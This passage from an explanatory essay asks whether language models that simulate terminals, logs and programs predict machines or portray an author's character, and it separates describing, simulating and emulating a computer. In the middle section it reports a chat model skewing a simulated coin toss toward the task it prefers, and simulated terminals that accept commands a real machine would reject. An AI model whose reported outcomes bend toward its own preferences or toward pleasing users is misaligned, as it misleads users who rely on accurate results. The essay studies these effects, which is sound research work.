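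Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets even where they conflict. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through an article. Starting the network in the average state for one type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time.

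But the hidden cause in this experiment doesn't have to be a person. If the three types of author were three computers with different files, the network would learn to tell them apart in the same way. Andreas shows that models can infer what produced a text, which supports the breadth argument as much as the role reading.

The role reading can be written in the same form as the sum over machine states in the first section:

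p(o | h, a) = Σᵣ p(r | h) · p(o | r, h, a)

Here r stands for a possible writer of the output. If that writer pasted the output of a real machine, p(o | r, h, a) is the machine's own distribution, so predicting the writer means predicting the machine. The two readings differ only when the writer makes up the output.

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author and a chatbot's Assistant to one of the author's characters. They credit earlier versions of the idea, dating from 2022 to 2025. Their characters can be nonhuman, such as the voice assistant Alexa. Calling an automatic weather station a character would stretch the term and explain no more than calling it a process, because it has no beliefs, aims or personality.

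### Raw logs and chat instructions

The role reading explains more when a user asks a chat model to act as a terminal than when a base model continues a log. The log looks like machine output, but the chat contains a user's request and an assistant who has agreed to it, so the likely continuation depends on what such an assistant would write.

Even a chat model can continue machine text in which no assistant appears. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation. Instead of a poem, the model wrote closing quotation marks and brackets, then settings for a notebook file, including the Python version, 3.12.7. It had apparently treated the request as text stored inside such a file. Software normally writes these settings, so the idea that the model is playing a role explains little about this output.

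Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. The prompt described a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks Claude had to do, one it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The prompt ended in the user's turn, just before the result. In one example, 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's continuations gave the result that led to the preferred task, and 1% gave the other result. The bias appeared across many variants of the prompt, while the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

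The outcome of a real coin flip doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but chat training evidently made the outcome of a simulated one depend on the Assistant's preferences, even though the Assistant wasn't the one speaking. The base model gave even odds, which suggests that predicting text doesn't require this influence.

### Which errors would tell the readings apart

If an assistant is making up a terminal's output, we would expect errors that please the user. WorldSim ran a Windows program that a Linux machine would have rejected, and simulated household games accepted commands that the real game refused. These errors fit the role reading, since terminals aren't designed to please users. They also fit a model trained on more successful commands than failed ones.

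Other errors come from how the network computes, and resemble neither a person's mistakes nor a real computer's faults. Claude 3.5 Haiku miscounted the length of a line because of the characters `@@`, and CodeLlama treated a pill as gone from two boxes when it had been removed from only one.

Marks and colleagues explain why mechanical errors can't refute the role reading. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Likewise, a mistake that no person would make can be a model's failed portrayal of a competent character. Human-looking errors don't prove the role reading either, since a good predictor should reproduce the mistakes people make in its training documents.

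A better test would keep the machine the same and change who seems to be writing. Researchers could put the same files and commands into a raw log, a tutorial written by a beginner and a chat with Degrave's instructions, and compare only the outputs that the transcript determines. If the model gave more wrong outputs in the tutorial, it would be predicting the beginner as well as the machine. If invalid commands succeeded only in the chat, the Assistant would be the likely cause.

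Researchers could also intervene on the network. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that made a chatbot more sycophantic by strengthening a feature in its activations. If a simulated terminal's output depends on the Assistant's character, strengthening that feature should make commands that ought to fail appear to succeed more often. Otherwise, it should make little difference.

On present evidence, the role reading is useful for chat models but adds little for base models. It helps explain the biased coin and perhaps the obliging terminals. It doesn't explain how a model produces the correct output of an unfamiliar program, because an author writing down that output would still have to work it out.

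### Simulating, emulating and describing

People say that a language model describes, simulates or emulates a computer, and these words mean different things. Describing a computer means stating facts about it, such as that `rm` deletes a file and prints nothing. Simulating it means responding to a user's commands with output like the real machine's, by whatever method. Emulating it means reproducing its changes of state exactly, so that every program gives the same result as on the original. Emulators of old game consoles do this, which is why they can run games that the emulators' developers never tested.

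For a machine without randomness, the requirement for emulation can be written as

φ(u(m, a)) = F(φ(m), a)

where m is the emulator's internal state, u updates it after a command a, F is the real machine's rule for changing state, and φ translates the emulator's states into the machine's. Updating and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then updating.

This requirement is too easy to meet if φ can be any translation. A transcript of every command since the machine started determines the machine's state, but a φ that recovers the state by rerunning those commands is itself simulating the machine. A convincing case needs a simple φ and evidence that the model's output depends on the state φ recovers. The linear probes for the Othello board, together with the interventions, come close to this for a single game.

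Language models can describe rules that they fail to follow, as many did in the tests with redefined operators. Similarly, a model that can state what the manual says about `rm` may still fail to treat a file as deleted ten commands after removing it.

The evidence supports emulation only under narrow conditions. Schuurmans and colleagues got models to follow every rule of a small universal computer, but they checked each rule beforehand and supplied a special loop. An execution trace also reproduces a program's changes of state, but only for the variables it lists and only until the first mistake. For whole environments, even GPT-6 Astra passed just under half of the items in GlobeBench in October 2026, far short of the exactness that emulation requires.

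A simulation can reproduce a system's general behaviour without being exact. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) reports that large forecasting models preserved the overall shape and statistics of chaotic systems after their exact predictions had failed. Those were not language models, but the same distinction applies when a language model simulates a server. The simulated log can have a realistic mix of requests and errors without matching what any particular server did. Someone could use such a log to practise reading logs, but not to find out why a real server crashed.

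For some processes, a correct simulation does the same job as the original. If a simulated interpreter correctly gives a program's output as 33, the user has the same answer they would get by running the code. But a simulated backup doesn't copy the user's files, even if its log matches what a real backup would print.
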